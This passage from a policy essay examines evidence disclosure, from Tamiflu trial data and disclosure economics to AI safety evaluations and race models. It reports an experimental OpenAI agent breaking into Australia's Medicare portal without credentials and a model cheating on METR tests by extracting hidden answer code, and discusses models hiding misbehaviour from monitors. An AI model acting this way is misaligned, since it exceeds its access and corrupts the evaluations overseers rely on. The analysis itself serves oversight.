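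The comparison of all patients is closer to how a stockpile would be used, since doctors in a pandemic prescribe based on symptoms. But a larger share of people with symptoms would have influenza during a pandemic than in an ordinary winter, so the true benefit should lie between the two estimates if both are sound.

Records of patients already in hospital seemed to show a much larger benefit. In the study that the Chief Medical Officer cited to MPs, patients treated early died half as often, but several statisticians objected to how it handled the time before treatment. Suppose 1,050 patients arrive at a hospital and 50 die on the first day, before anyone can treat them. Doctors give a useless drug to half of the remaining 1,000, and 50 die in each half. If researchers count the first-day deaths as untreated, 10 percent of treated patients died, compared with 18 percent of untreated ones.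 The drug appears to cut the death rate by nearly half because patients had to survive the first day to receive it.

Bias can also make a drug look less effective, because doctors may give it first to the sickest patients. In 2016, the Cochrane team reviewed the evidence from the 2009 pandemic and found no effect on deaths. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, published the same year, still concluded that patient records consistently favoured the drug for severe cases. It recommended a stockpile for those cases and acknowledged that nobody could explain the gap between a modest effect in healthy people and a large one on deaths.

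Later trials have not confirmed the large effect. In 2023, Ryan Hanula and colleagues pooled 15 outpatient trials and could not show that the drug reduced hospital admissions. In 2024, Ya Gao and colleagues reviewed a few small trials in hospital patients and found that it might shorten a stay by about a day and a half, but they could not tell whether it saved lives. The review of 73 trials found little or no effect on deaths, and the 2026 intensive care results pointed towards harm, so the main use still in dispute is early treatment of high-risk patients. A large trial during the 2009 pandemic could have settled much of this, but nobody ran one.

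Tom Jefferson, a member of the Cochrane team, also sued Roche in the United States under a law that lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf. He alleged that misleading claims had led the government to buy about $1.5 billion of the drug. Such a case is difficult because the government's own regulator had stated on the label that nobody had shown the drug to reduce complications.

### Why silence is informative

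Roche withheld most of its reports for years, and a buyer could have drawn a conclusion from that alone. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why. Suppose a firm has a test result between 0 (worthless) and 1 (excellent), with every value equally likely. Buyers know that the firm has a result, and they pay according to the quality they expect. The firm can prove its result but cannot fake it.

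If every firm stayed silent, buyers would expect a result of 0.5, so a firm with a result above 0.5 would gain by publishing. Once those firms publish, buyers know that a silent firm's result is below 0.5 and expect 0.25, so firms between 0.25 and 0.5 publish as well. This continues until only the worst possible firm has nothing to gain from publishing. Firms publish without a law requiring it because buyers treat silence as bad news.

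The argument fails if buyers do not know whether the firm has a result, a case Ronald Dye analysed in 1985. Firms that have run no test are also silent, so a firm with a poor result can stay silent and buyers cannot tell it apart from them.

Let q be the probability that the firm has a result, and let t be the level below which firms hide. Silent firms are then a mixture. A share 1 − q has no result and an average quality of 0.5, and a share q × t has a result below t, with an average of t/2. A firm whose result is exactly t must gain nothing by either choice, so t has to equal what buyers expect from a silent firm:

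t = [(1 − q) × 0.5 + q × t × t/2] / [(1 − q) + q × t]

The solution is t = s / (1 + s), where s is the square root of 1 − q. If the firm has a result half the time, s is 0.71 and the firm hides anything below 0.41. If it has one 90 percent of the time, s is 0.32 and it hides anything below 0.24. The probability that a silent firm is hiding something is 1 − s.

| Probability that the firm has a result | It hides results below | Probability that a silent firm is hiding one |
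|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.49 | 5% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |

A government can therefore learn more without seeing any results, just by making it public that a test has taken place, for example by requiring companies to list every trial in a register before it starts. But the results that stay hidden are always the worst ones, and those matter most to a safety regulator, even if a buyer comparing products may be able to tolerate not seeing them.

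Buyers also have to be sceptical for this to work. In laboratory experiments, Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that people who received no report did not lower their estimates enough. Governments behaved similarly with Tamiflu. After 2009 everyone involved knew that Roche had the reports, so q was effectively 1, and a sceptical buyer would have lowered its estimate of the drug or refused to reorder until it saw them. Britain kept replacing its stock, perhaps because officials assumed that the regulators had seen everything. Unlike an academic reviewer, a large buyer can make publication a condition of its next order.

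Even then, a company's silence doesn't prove that its product is ineffective. The Tamiflu reports, once released, showed that the drug worked a little. Companies also withhold documents out of habit or on legal advice, and buyers can infer less from a refusal if they know that publishing would hurt the company for other reasons.

### What AI developers hold and what they publish

Outsiders at least know that a new drug went through trials, because a regulator would not license it otherwise. Frontier AI developers run many more tests than they have to disclose, and they hold the records.

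| Evidence | Who holds it | What outsiders usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of a model before release | the developer, and any outside testers it invites | a system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model |
| Tests of models for internal use | the developer | what the developer chooses to announce |
| Logs of training runs and of what agents did | the developer | incidents that the developer finds and reports |
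| Traces of an AI agent breaking into a system | the developer, and the victim if it notices | what either one reports |
| Computing power used for safety | the developer | an occasional figure |

System cards contain a good deal of information, but the developer decides what goes into them, much as a drug company decides what goes into a journal article about its trial. *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* reports that researchers at IQWiG, the German institute that assesses medicines, compared journal publications with full study reports on 12 items about each trial's methods and outcomes. The full reports gave complete information on 90 percent of the items, and the journal publications on 46 percent.

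Publication usually follows release, so a model that a company never releases may leave no public record. Self-reported figures have a similar weakness. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October 2026 that the share of computing power going to alignment, the effort to make models do what people intend, had risen to a "low double-digit percentage". He may well be right, but outsiders cannot check the number or compare it with Anthropic's figure of 6 percent, which covers only research computing.

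### The agent in the Medicare portal

Kwon was at the inquiry because of an unreleased model. In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental agent without the full safeguards of its public products. It asked the agent how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. The agent had trouble finding the figure in public sources, and at the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, it found a way to make the server follow its instructions without an account or password.

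IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) repeats much of OpenAI's account. The agent ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened anyone's medical records.

The dates below come mostly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament.

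| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in California) | the agent enters the portal |
| by 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach, during a review that followed the attack on Hugging Face |
| 1 September | Sam Altman of OpenAI meets Australia's deputy prime minister; nobody raises the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security flaws |
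| 11 September | staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, see the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | the agency confirms the flaw |
| 22 September | OpenAI briefs officials in a technical meeting |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public |

The detail about the meeting on 1 September comes from Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian report based on Guardian Australia's coverage. According to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Thủ tướng Australia cảnh cáo OpenAI sau vụ thâm nhập dữ liệu*, a minister said the government did not fully understand what the agent had done until the briefing on 22 September.

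In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for both the breach and its response. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon told the hearing the company had "wanted to understand more of the facts" before it contacted anyone, but had since concluded that it was better to report with partial information. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports his further explanation that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and so wrote to technical staff, which he also called a mistake.

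The report was inaccurate despite the wait. OpenAI's email of 10 September said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but its public statement later that month listed credentials among the things the agent had retrieved. An early report marked as provisional would have let the agency start changing passwords and closing the flaw in August, and OpenAI could have corrected it later.

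OpenAI took 54 days to notice the breach and, after documenting it, another 29 days to report it, so detection accounted for about two-thirds of the total delay. TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that the government may require AI companies to disclose breaches by their products, modelled on a rule that gives firms 72 hours to disclose an intrusion. If the clock had started on 12 August, the government would have known by 15 August, still eight weeks after the event, so quicker detection would have helped more. OpenAI now monitors training runs in real time, and Kwon told the committee that this had allowed it to report a later incident in New South Wales within 48 hours.

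The disclosure game does not help a government in this position. In June nobody in Canberra had reason to think that an AI company held a record of its own agent inside Medicare's systems, so officials could infer nothing from the company's silence. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have found the breach by itself. But after the attack on Hugging Face, officials could reasonably have asked each developer whether it had searched its logs for their agencies.

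Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no such case in Australia. That is more informative than no disclosure, but the committee had to take the company's word for both the search and its result.

A firm can also avoid having bad results to disclose by not looking for them. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, and it is reviewing around 50 petabytes of data at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the review goes back to November 2025. A competitor that never searched its logs would have nothing to report and would get no bad press. If the law punishes only the incidents that companies disclose, it rewards companies that do not search. A duty to report therefore needs to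 come with a duty to keep and search logs. Lawmakers can also offer some protection for prompt reports, as American aviation authorities do for pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes.

### The case for confidentiality

Some secrecy protects people other than the evidence holder. Doshi and colleagues accept that full trial reports can contain patients' details and commercial secrets, and that opponents of a drug might search large datasets for misleading results. They argue that companies can remove the personal details and that critics can register their analysis plans in advance, as Doshi's team did. They found no commercially sensitive information in the reports they obtained from the EMA.

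European regulators replied in *Open Clinical Trial Data for All?* (Eichler, Abadie and colleagues, 2012). They agreed that the existing secrecy could not last, but wanted firm protection for patients' privacy and high standards for outside analyses, since a careless analysis could frighten people away from a useful medicine.

Security is a stronger reason to withhold evidence about AI than it was for Tamiflu. Until the agency fixed the flaw, a full account of how the agent entered the Medicare portal would have shown others how to do the same. Detailed results from tests of a model's knowledge of biological weapons could show which questions it answers best. Logs also contain users' private conversations, and training records contain methods that competitors would like to copy.

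These are reasons to limit who sees the evidence and when, but they rarely justify withholding it from everyone. The victim of a breach needs the technical details at once, a regulator can read test results under a duty of secrecy, and the public can read an account once the flaw is fixed. Hiding that an incident happened, or how many tests a company ran, is much harder to justify on these grounds because those facts give an attacker almost no help.

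### What each legal power brings into view

Governments have begun to create ways of getting at the evidence, and they differ in what they force a company to show.

| Remedy | What it brings into view | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report incidents | incidents the company has found and that fit the legal definition | incidents it has not looked for |
| Information requests by the European Commission | documents that officials ask for | records they do not know to ask for |
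| Independent audits, required in Illinois from 2028 | whatever the auditor's remit covers | events outside the remit or after the audit |
| California's registry of auditors | who the auditors are | everything in the developer's files |
| Evaluators embedded in the firm | work in progress, including unreleased models | whatever the access agreement excludes |

How much a reporting duty achieves depends on how it defines an incident. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Most of its categories apply only when there is death, injury or a sign of catastrophic risk, so it would probably not have covered the Medicare breach. A definition based on what the model did, such as entering a system without permission, would cover such cases before anyone is hurt.

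Under the European Union's AI Act, the Commission can require a company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe to hand over documents, and can test the model if the documents are not enough. It can fine a company that refuses or misleads it up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. They are considerable, but the EMA also had the power to demand complete trial reports from Roche. A request for a named product's safety file would not have uncovered the Medicare breach, but a request for every case since November 2025 in which an agent entered an outside system without permission might have. It is also less clear how far the powers cover a model that a company only tests internally.

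Audits do not depend on officials knowing what to ask, provided that auditors can choose which logs to sample. If the company picks the sample, the auditors will see about as much as a reader of system cards. Even with annual audits, the Medicare breach might have gone unnoticed for up to a year, although the prospect of an audit gives a company a reason to search its own logs beforehand. A registry of auditors makes audits more credible by letting people see who carried them out and whether those auditors have a record of poor work, but it does not oblige any developer to open its files.

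Audits and reports also have to cover how a model reached its answer. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation researcher at the University of Sydney, calls for developers to give the government regular evaluation updates that focus on the paths agents take. A test that recorded only whether the agent found the spending figure would have counted the break-in as completing the task.

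Embedded evaluators, whom Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged in September 2026 to admit, could see which tests a company ran and which it abandoned while the work was under way. The company then could not hide a poor result by claiming that it had never looked. This comes closest to the situation in which Grossman and Milgrom's argument holds, but only if the evaluators can tell someone outside the company what they know. If they need the company's consent to speak, they become a second party holding evidence that outsiders cannot obtain. The access agreement should name the officials whom evaluators may contact without permission and the kinds of event that they must report.

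## Reading evidence that is incomplete or disputed

Public evidence may still leave a decision-maker unsure what to do. In the summer of 2025, while developers were switching on precautionary biology safeguards, researchers tested whether AI helps novices in a laboratory. Readers drew opposite conclusions from the results.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The 77 people in one group could use the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

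Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to work out which supplies they needed. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main outcome, the number of people who completed the three central tasks.

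Four of the 77 novices with AI succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but because so few people succeeded, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting novices' success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

Other results leaned towards AI. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly on growing cells (69 against 55 percent), though none of the differences was statistically significant. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference on that task was significant (80 against 63 percent). After the trial had produced so few successes, the researchers also pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task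 of this kind, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper limit matches that of the earlier interval by coincidence. This analysis deserves less trust than the registered one because it was chosen after the results were in, but it uses far more of the data.

The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect of AI when successes were this rare. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. They calculated that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

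These figures show how far the result should change someone's mind. An official might have thought there was a 20 percent chance that AI doubles a novice's odds and an 80 percent chance that it does nothing. The trial would find no significant difference 64 percent of the time if AI doubled the odds, and at least 95 percent of the time if it did nothing, so that finding should lower the official's estimate of a doubling from 20 to about 14 percent. If the official had instead seen a 20 percent chance of a tripling, that estimate should fall to between 6 and 7 percent.

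Participants could use Claude Opus 4, the model for which Anthropic had activated stronger protections a month before the trial. The result makes it less likely that the protections were needed, but does not show that they were unnecessary. Anthropic's policy concerns people with basic scientific training, while the trial admitted only people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Participants had 156 hours, but a determined attacker could take years. On the other hand, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

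The trial also cannot show how well the filters work, because they were switched off. No result would be enough to decide whether Anthropic should remove them as long as "cannot rule out" has no probability attached.

### Evidence since the trial

No newer laboratory trial appears to have tested novices with models from 2026. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, explains why in a post for METR (2026). The trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of a leading set of computer-based biology questions, but it needed four people's full attention for more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. He proposes running two such trials a year to check the quicker tests that developers run on every model. He accepts that this works only if a developer can still tighten the safeguards after release, so it would not suit open-weight models.

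Tests on computers have produced very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, and they beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The bottom of that interval is just above the top of the laboratory trial's. The studies conflict only if answering questions and working at a bench are the same skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. It adds that people with some university biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers.

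A later reanalysis changed the interpretation of the laboratory trial's result. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) studied the task in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and assemble them. The original analysis recorded 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that a lack of hands-on skill was the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and used the wrong ones. According to their notebooks, only 29 used a combination and a method that could have worked. The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore as high as 41 percent (12 of 29), compared with 21 percent on the original count.

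The mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. If a better model had steered all 60 people who requested materials to the right choice, and 41 percent of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed this task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, since people who chose correctly in 2025 may also have been more careful at the bench. Even so, the possible gain makes a result for mid-2025 models a poor guide to later ones.

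*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that inexperience was never as strong a barrier as many people assume. It distinguishes basic techniques, which a beginner can learn in days or weeks, from expert judgement, which takes years and may not be necessary to cause harm. The trial partly supports this view, because 55 percent of the people without AI kept cells growing, far more than its designers had expected. But over 90 percent of both groups failed to complete the three central tasks in eight weeks, which counts against it.

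### A score that depends on how cheating counts

People interpret the biology trial's one result differently, but some tests do not yield a single result. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Bengio and colleagues had already reported that models were increasingly exploiting loopholes in tests.

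| How METR treats a cheating attempt | Estimated horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| as a failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| discards it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| as a success | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts was not a neutral choice, because it removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative about a strong model.

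A decision-maker can still use the range. If a rule requires safeguards at a horizon of four hours, GPT-5.6 Sol reaches that threshold under every scoring method, since even the lowest interval starts at five hours. If the threshold is 40 hours, the answer depends on the scoring, and the decision-maker has to decide which method fits the danger. An employer who wants honest work should count cheating as failure. Someone worried about cyberattacks should give cheating more weight, because attackers need to find ways around the rules. Even so, stealing the answer to a 200-hour task does not show that a model can do 200 hours of work.

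The high rate of cheating is also a finding that does not depend on the horizon. METR combined it with other evidence, including OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI abilities, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones in software and research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* adds that the model's strict score is about level with that of Claude Opus 4.6 and below that of Claude Mythos. METR's conclusion is reasonable, but it relies partly on figures from OpenAI, which developed the model.

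Another option is to measure people working with a model instead of the model alone. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with the newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. This design compares two models directly, so it does not need ever longer tasks, although cheating can make a script look faster too.

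### What a faulty test does to a staged purchase

A staged purchase relies on the test between its two payments. In the running example, protection prevents 60 percent of a loss of 1,000 (in millions of pounds) and costs 30 at once, or 5 now and 25 after a positive test. If the test misses 20 percent of real dangers, paying at once is better above about 18 percent. Now suppose it also raises a false alarm in 10 percent of harmless cases. With p as the probability that the danger is real, the expected cost of staging has three parts:

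- the first payment, which is always 5;
- if the danger is real, 0.8 × (25 + 400) + 0.2 × 1,000 = 540;
- if it is not, 0.1 × 25 = 2.5 for false alarms.

The total is 5 + 540p + 2.5(1 − p), or 7.5 + 537.5p. Paying at once costs 30 + 400p, which is less when p is above 16.4 percent (22.5 ÷ 137.5). Doing nothing is cheaper than either when p is below about 1.6 percent.

| Probability before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result | Cost of staging | Cost of paying at once |
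|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14% | 0.5% | 18 | 38 |
| 6% | 34% | 1.4% | 40 | 54 |
| 10% | 47% | 2.4% | 61 | 70 |
| 20% | 67% | 5.3% | 115 | 110 |

The 16.4 percent is the starting probability that a negative result lowers to exactly 4.2 percent. As before, once the government has paid the first 5, completing the purchase is worthwhile if the probability is above 4.2 percent. If the government starts above 16.4 percent, it should complete the purchase even after a negative result, so the test cannot change the decision and is not a measurement in the sense used here.

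The errors of a real study can be much larger. The biology trial would have missed a doubling of the odds 64 percent of the time, and had a false alarm rate of at most 5 percent. If a government made its second payment depend on a test that weak, paying at once would be cheaper whenever the probability that the risk is real exceeded about 6 percent. Waiting for the test would be worthwhile only in a narrow range below that.

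### A procedure for contested evidence

Officials can do most of the work of interpreting disputed evidence before they receive it. The four steps below require no special statistics, and each would have prevented some of the confusion over the biology trial or METR's time horizon.

1. **Write down which result would change the decision.** The note should cover inconclusive results and scoring. A regulator that used time horizons could have decided before June 2026 how to count cheating. Afterwards, anyone who chose a method could also see which answer it gave. Righetti found it useful that the trial's team had collected predictions in advance, because the result could then surprise people.

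2. **Ask who produced the evidence and what is missing.** Two funders paid for the biology trial, the Frontier Model Forum, which AI developers set up, and Sentinel Bio, which supports work on biological risk. Each had one representative on the advisory board, but neither had authority over the design. Rodriguez, Jia and their co-authors mostly work at SecureBio, an organisation concerned with the danger they describe. None of this makes the findings wrong. It tells a reader where to look first, such as which task the reanalysis chose to examine. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR reports that they changed none of its conclusions but adds that OpenAI could legally have blocked those based on private information, so the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A reader should also list the studies that do not exist or have not appeared,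 as Britain failed to do with the Tamiflu trials. For AI and biology, the main gap is a laboratory trial of people who already have some training.

3. **Separate "no effect found" from "no effect".** The way to do this is to check whether the interval includes an effect large enough to matter. If the government would act only on a fivefold increase in novices' success, the biology trial is strong evidence against acting, since its interval ends at 2.62. If an increase of half would be enough, the trial settles almost nothing. The team's own summary in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* is accurate. It claims "some confidence there was not a large effect".

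4. **Record dissent in a form that events can test.** A note that some experts disagreed is of little use later. The record should state what each dissenter expects to happen and what would change their mind. Rodriguez and colleagues, for instance, expect that a repeat of the trial with newer models could find a larger effect. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* proposes that decision-makers also keep a register of what they do not understand and whether it matters, and that they explain any conflict between their case and outside sources. The proposal includes tests of whether the person who signs really grasps the argument, though nobody has yet tried those tests in practice.

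### When forecasts and trials disagree

Experts had expected a much clearer result from the biology trial. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
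| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result of the trial | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The trial's results should replace the forecasts of how many people would succeed. If the true success rate with AI had been 27 percent, the chance of four or fewer of the 77 people succeeding would have been about one in a million.

The effect of AI is harder to estimate, because the trial provides only weak evidence on it and the forecasts still carry some information. The overall median forecasts imply that AI multiplies success by 2.25 (27 ÷ 12), while the trial's estimate is 0.79, with a wide interval. The usual method is to weight each source by its precision, so the combined estimate depends on how sure the forecasters are.

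| Forecasters' 95 percent range around 2.25 | Combined estimate |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 0.75 to 6.75 | 1.4 |
| 0.2 to 22.5 | 1.0 |

The trial result barely changes a confident forecast but largely overrides a vague one. People whose forecast of the success rate without AI was twice the actual rate have reason to widen their range, so the lower rows are more sensible than the first. Officials might also give more weight to the superforecasters, who came closest, but the groups were small and the differences between them could be due to chance.

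No trial can measure the probability of an attack, so a government has only forecasts of it. Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters for the probability that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3 percent before the forecasters saw the trial's result and 0.2 percent after. Of the 65 who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it.

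In the most useful part of the survey, forecasters said how they would respond to the results of trials that nobody has run yet. If 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it in a repeat trial, the forecasters' median probability of an outbreak would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. If an outbreak caused $1 trillion in damage, the extra 0.4 percentage points would add $4 billion a year to the expected loss. A safeguard that removed a quarter of that increase would be worth up to $1 billion a year. The trial measures how much AI helps, and the forecasts convert that measurement into a probability of harm. The conversion may be wrong, but because the forecasts are collected before anyone knows the trial's result, nobody can adjust them afterwards to reach a preferred answer.

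### Whether precaution can be refuted

A sceptic can reply that officials who treat every gap in the evidence as a danger will never change their minds. They take high scores on computer tests as a warning, and when a trial finds little effect, they answer that it was small, that the participants were unskilled and that newer models have since come out. All three points are true of the biology trial. But officials could make the last point after every trial, because developers release models faster than anyone can run a trial. If they rely on it, no result could lead them to drop a precaution.

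METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol makes two statements that are consistent, though they seem to invite the same complaint. METR found the model's visible misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because it suggests that OpenAI would also catch something worse. It added that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to hide it. If seeing misbehaviour makes a hidden problem less likely, not seeing any must make it more likely. Counting both as signs of danger would be a mistake, because someone whose estimate of a danger will rise whatever the test finds should raise it now and skip the test.

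On METR's position, a developer whose model behaves well could not show this with a clean record alone. METR thinks outsiders would need deep access to the company's internal systems to distinguish such a model from one whose misbehaviour goes undetected. One way to use that access would be to plant known misbehaviour and count how much of it the monitors catch. If they caught 95 cases out of 100, a clean record would be evidence that the model behaves well.

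A broader reply to the sceptic is that developers can specify in a rule what evidence would end it. A developer could promise to remove a biology filter if an outside group runs a trial with a 90 percent chance of detecting a doubling of novices' odds of success, and the trial finds no significant increase. With tasks as hard as those in the 2025 trial, this would take about 870 people, nearly six times as many as took part then. If the researchers chose tasks that 20 percent of people complete without AI, about 370 would be enough. Even if costs rose in proportion to the number of participants, the trial would cost less than $5 million.

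The promise has to state which models it covers, or the dispute will reopen with the next release. It could cover later models until one does clearly better on a fixed set of computer tests. The filter would then return until a new trial has results. The promise also has to specify trial participants who resemble the people in the threat, since a trial of complete novices would not show whether a model helps biology graduates.

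Righetti, by contrast, thinks researchers should spend less time proving that today's models are safe and more on learning to recognise dangerous ones, and that developers should build safeguards before a trial shows the need. He is probably right about a cheap filter that blocks few legitimate requests, and the money for an exit trial would be better spent elsewhere. The case for naming in advance the evidence that would end a precaution grows stronger as the precaution becomes more burdensome. It is strongest for a long halt in development or a ban on publishing a model's weights, because the people it restricts have most reason to ask what would end it.

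## Keeping the commitment under competition

A promise to hold back a model, or to reserve computing power for safety research, is an ongoing expense for a laboratory. Competitors that avoid this expense gain ground, and the laboratory may then decide that it can no longer keep its promise. Whether an early commitment lasts therefore depends partly on what rivals do and on whether others can observe it.

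### Two laboratories and one promise

Suppose two equally strong laboratories, A and B, each choose whether to invest in safety or skip it. Each cell lists A's payoff and then B's, counting profit and the laboratory's own share of any harm.

| | B invests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A invests | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| A skips | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If A and B choose only once, A does better by skipping whether or not B invests. It gets 8 instead of 6 if B invests, and 3 instead of 1 if B skips. B is in the same position, so both skip and get 3, although both would prefer the 6 they would get from both investing. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to invest does not help, because each still gains 2 by breaking its promise.

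Repetition helps because a laboratory that skips safety investment today may lose its rival's cooperation tomorrow. Suppose both invest until one catches the other skipping, after which both skip for good. Let δ be the present value of a payoff of 1 in the next round. δ is low if a laboratory is impatient or expects the race to end soon. A laboratory that cares about the future as much as the present, but expects a one-in-five chance each round that the race will end, has a δ of 0.8. Let d be the chance that the rival spots a skipped round.

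A laboratory that skips once gains 2 immediately. If its rival notices, it gets 3 instead of 6 in every later round, a loss worth 3δ / (1 − δ) today. Investing is the better choice if d times this loss is at least 2, which means

d ≥ 2(1 − δ) / (3δ).

| δ | Chance of detection needed per round |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7% |
| 0.8 | 17% (one in six) |
| 0.6 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 67% (two in three) |
| 0.4 | 100% |
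| below 0.4 | no chance is high enough |

At a δ of 0.8, a laboratory keeps its promise even if it would get away with breaking it five times out of six. Regulators can do little about how patient a company is, but they can raise the chance of detection through inspections and reporting rules, so keeping the commitment depends largely on observability. Observability stops deterring a laboratory that believes the next model will decide the race, because the laboratory no longer cares about the future rounds in which it would be punished for cheating.

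Permanent retaliation is also a harsh response to what may be a false alarm. Shorter retaliation would be more forgiving but would require better monitoring. If the laboratories resumed investing after three rounds of retaliation, the chance of detection needed at a δ of 0.8 would rise from 17 to 34 percent. If they resumed after one round, it would rise to 83 percent. Carrying out the threat would also be bad for everyone else, because the laboratory punishes its rival by neglecting safety.

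### What race models add

The payoffs in this game are invented, whereas models of AI races derive their payoffs from the number of competitors, the size of the danger and what competitors know about each other.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models teams in a single race to build the first transformative AI, each deciding how many precautions to take. Extra teams and extra enmity between them can increase the danger, and, more surprisingly, so can knowing more about each other's capabilities. If two hostile teams know that they are exactly level, each can win by being slightly less careful than the other, and they undercut each other until neither takes any precautions. This is consistent with the repeated game, in which a laboratory benefits from seeing whether its rival has kept a promise. In the single race, teams instead see how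 strong their rivals are and use that to calculate how much care to drop.

The number of competitors matters in later models too. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they all race even though reaching AGI has a negative value for them on average.

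*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) returns to the 18-month scenario with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe and adds three laboratories competing for a commercial prize. Each bears only part of the danger it creates but gets the full benefit of arriving early. A common rule chosen to maximise the laboratories' joint value would lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the risk to 6 percent. With two laboratories racing instead of three, the risk is 53 percent, and with four it is 81 percent. Gan set the strength of the competition so that three laboratories would race at full speed. The model therefore shows how much a common rule would change if real laboratories are competing this hard, but it is not evidence that they are.

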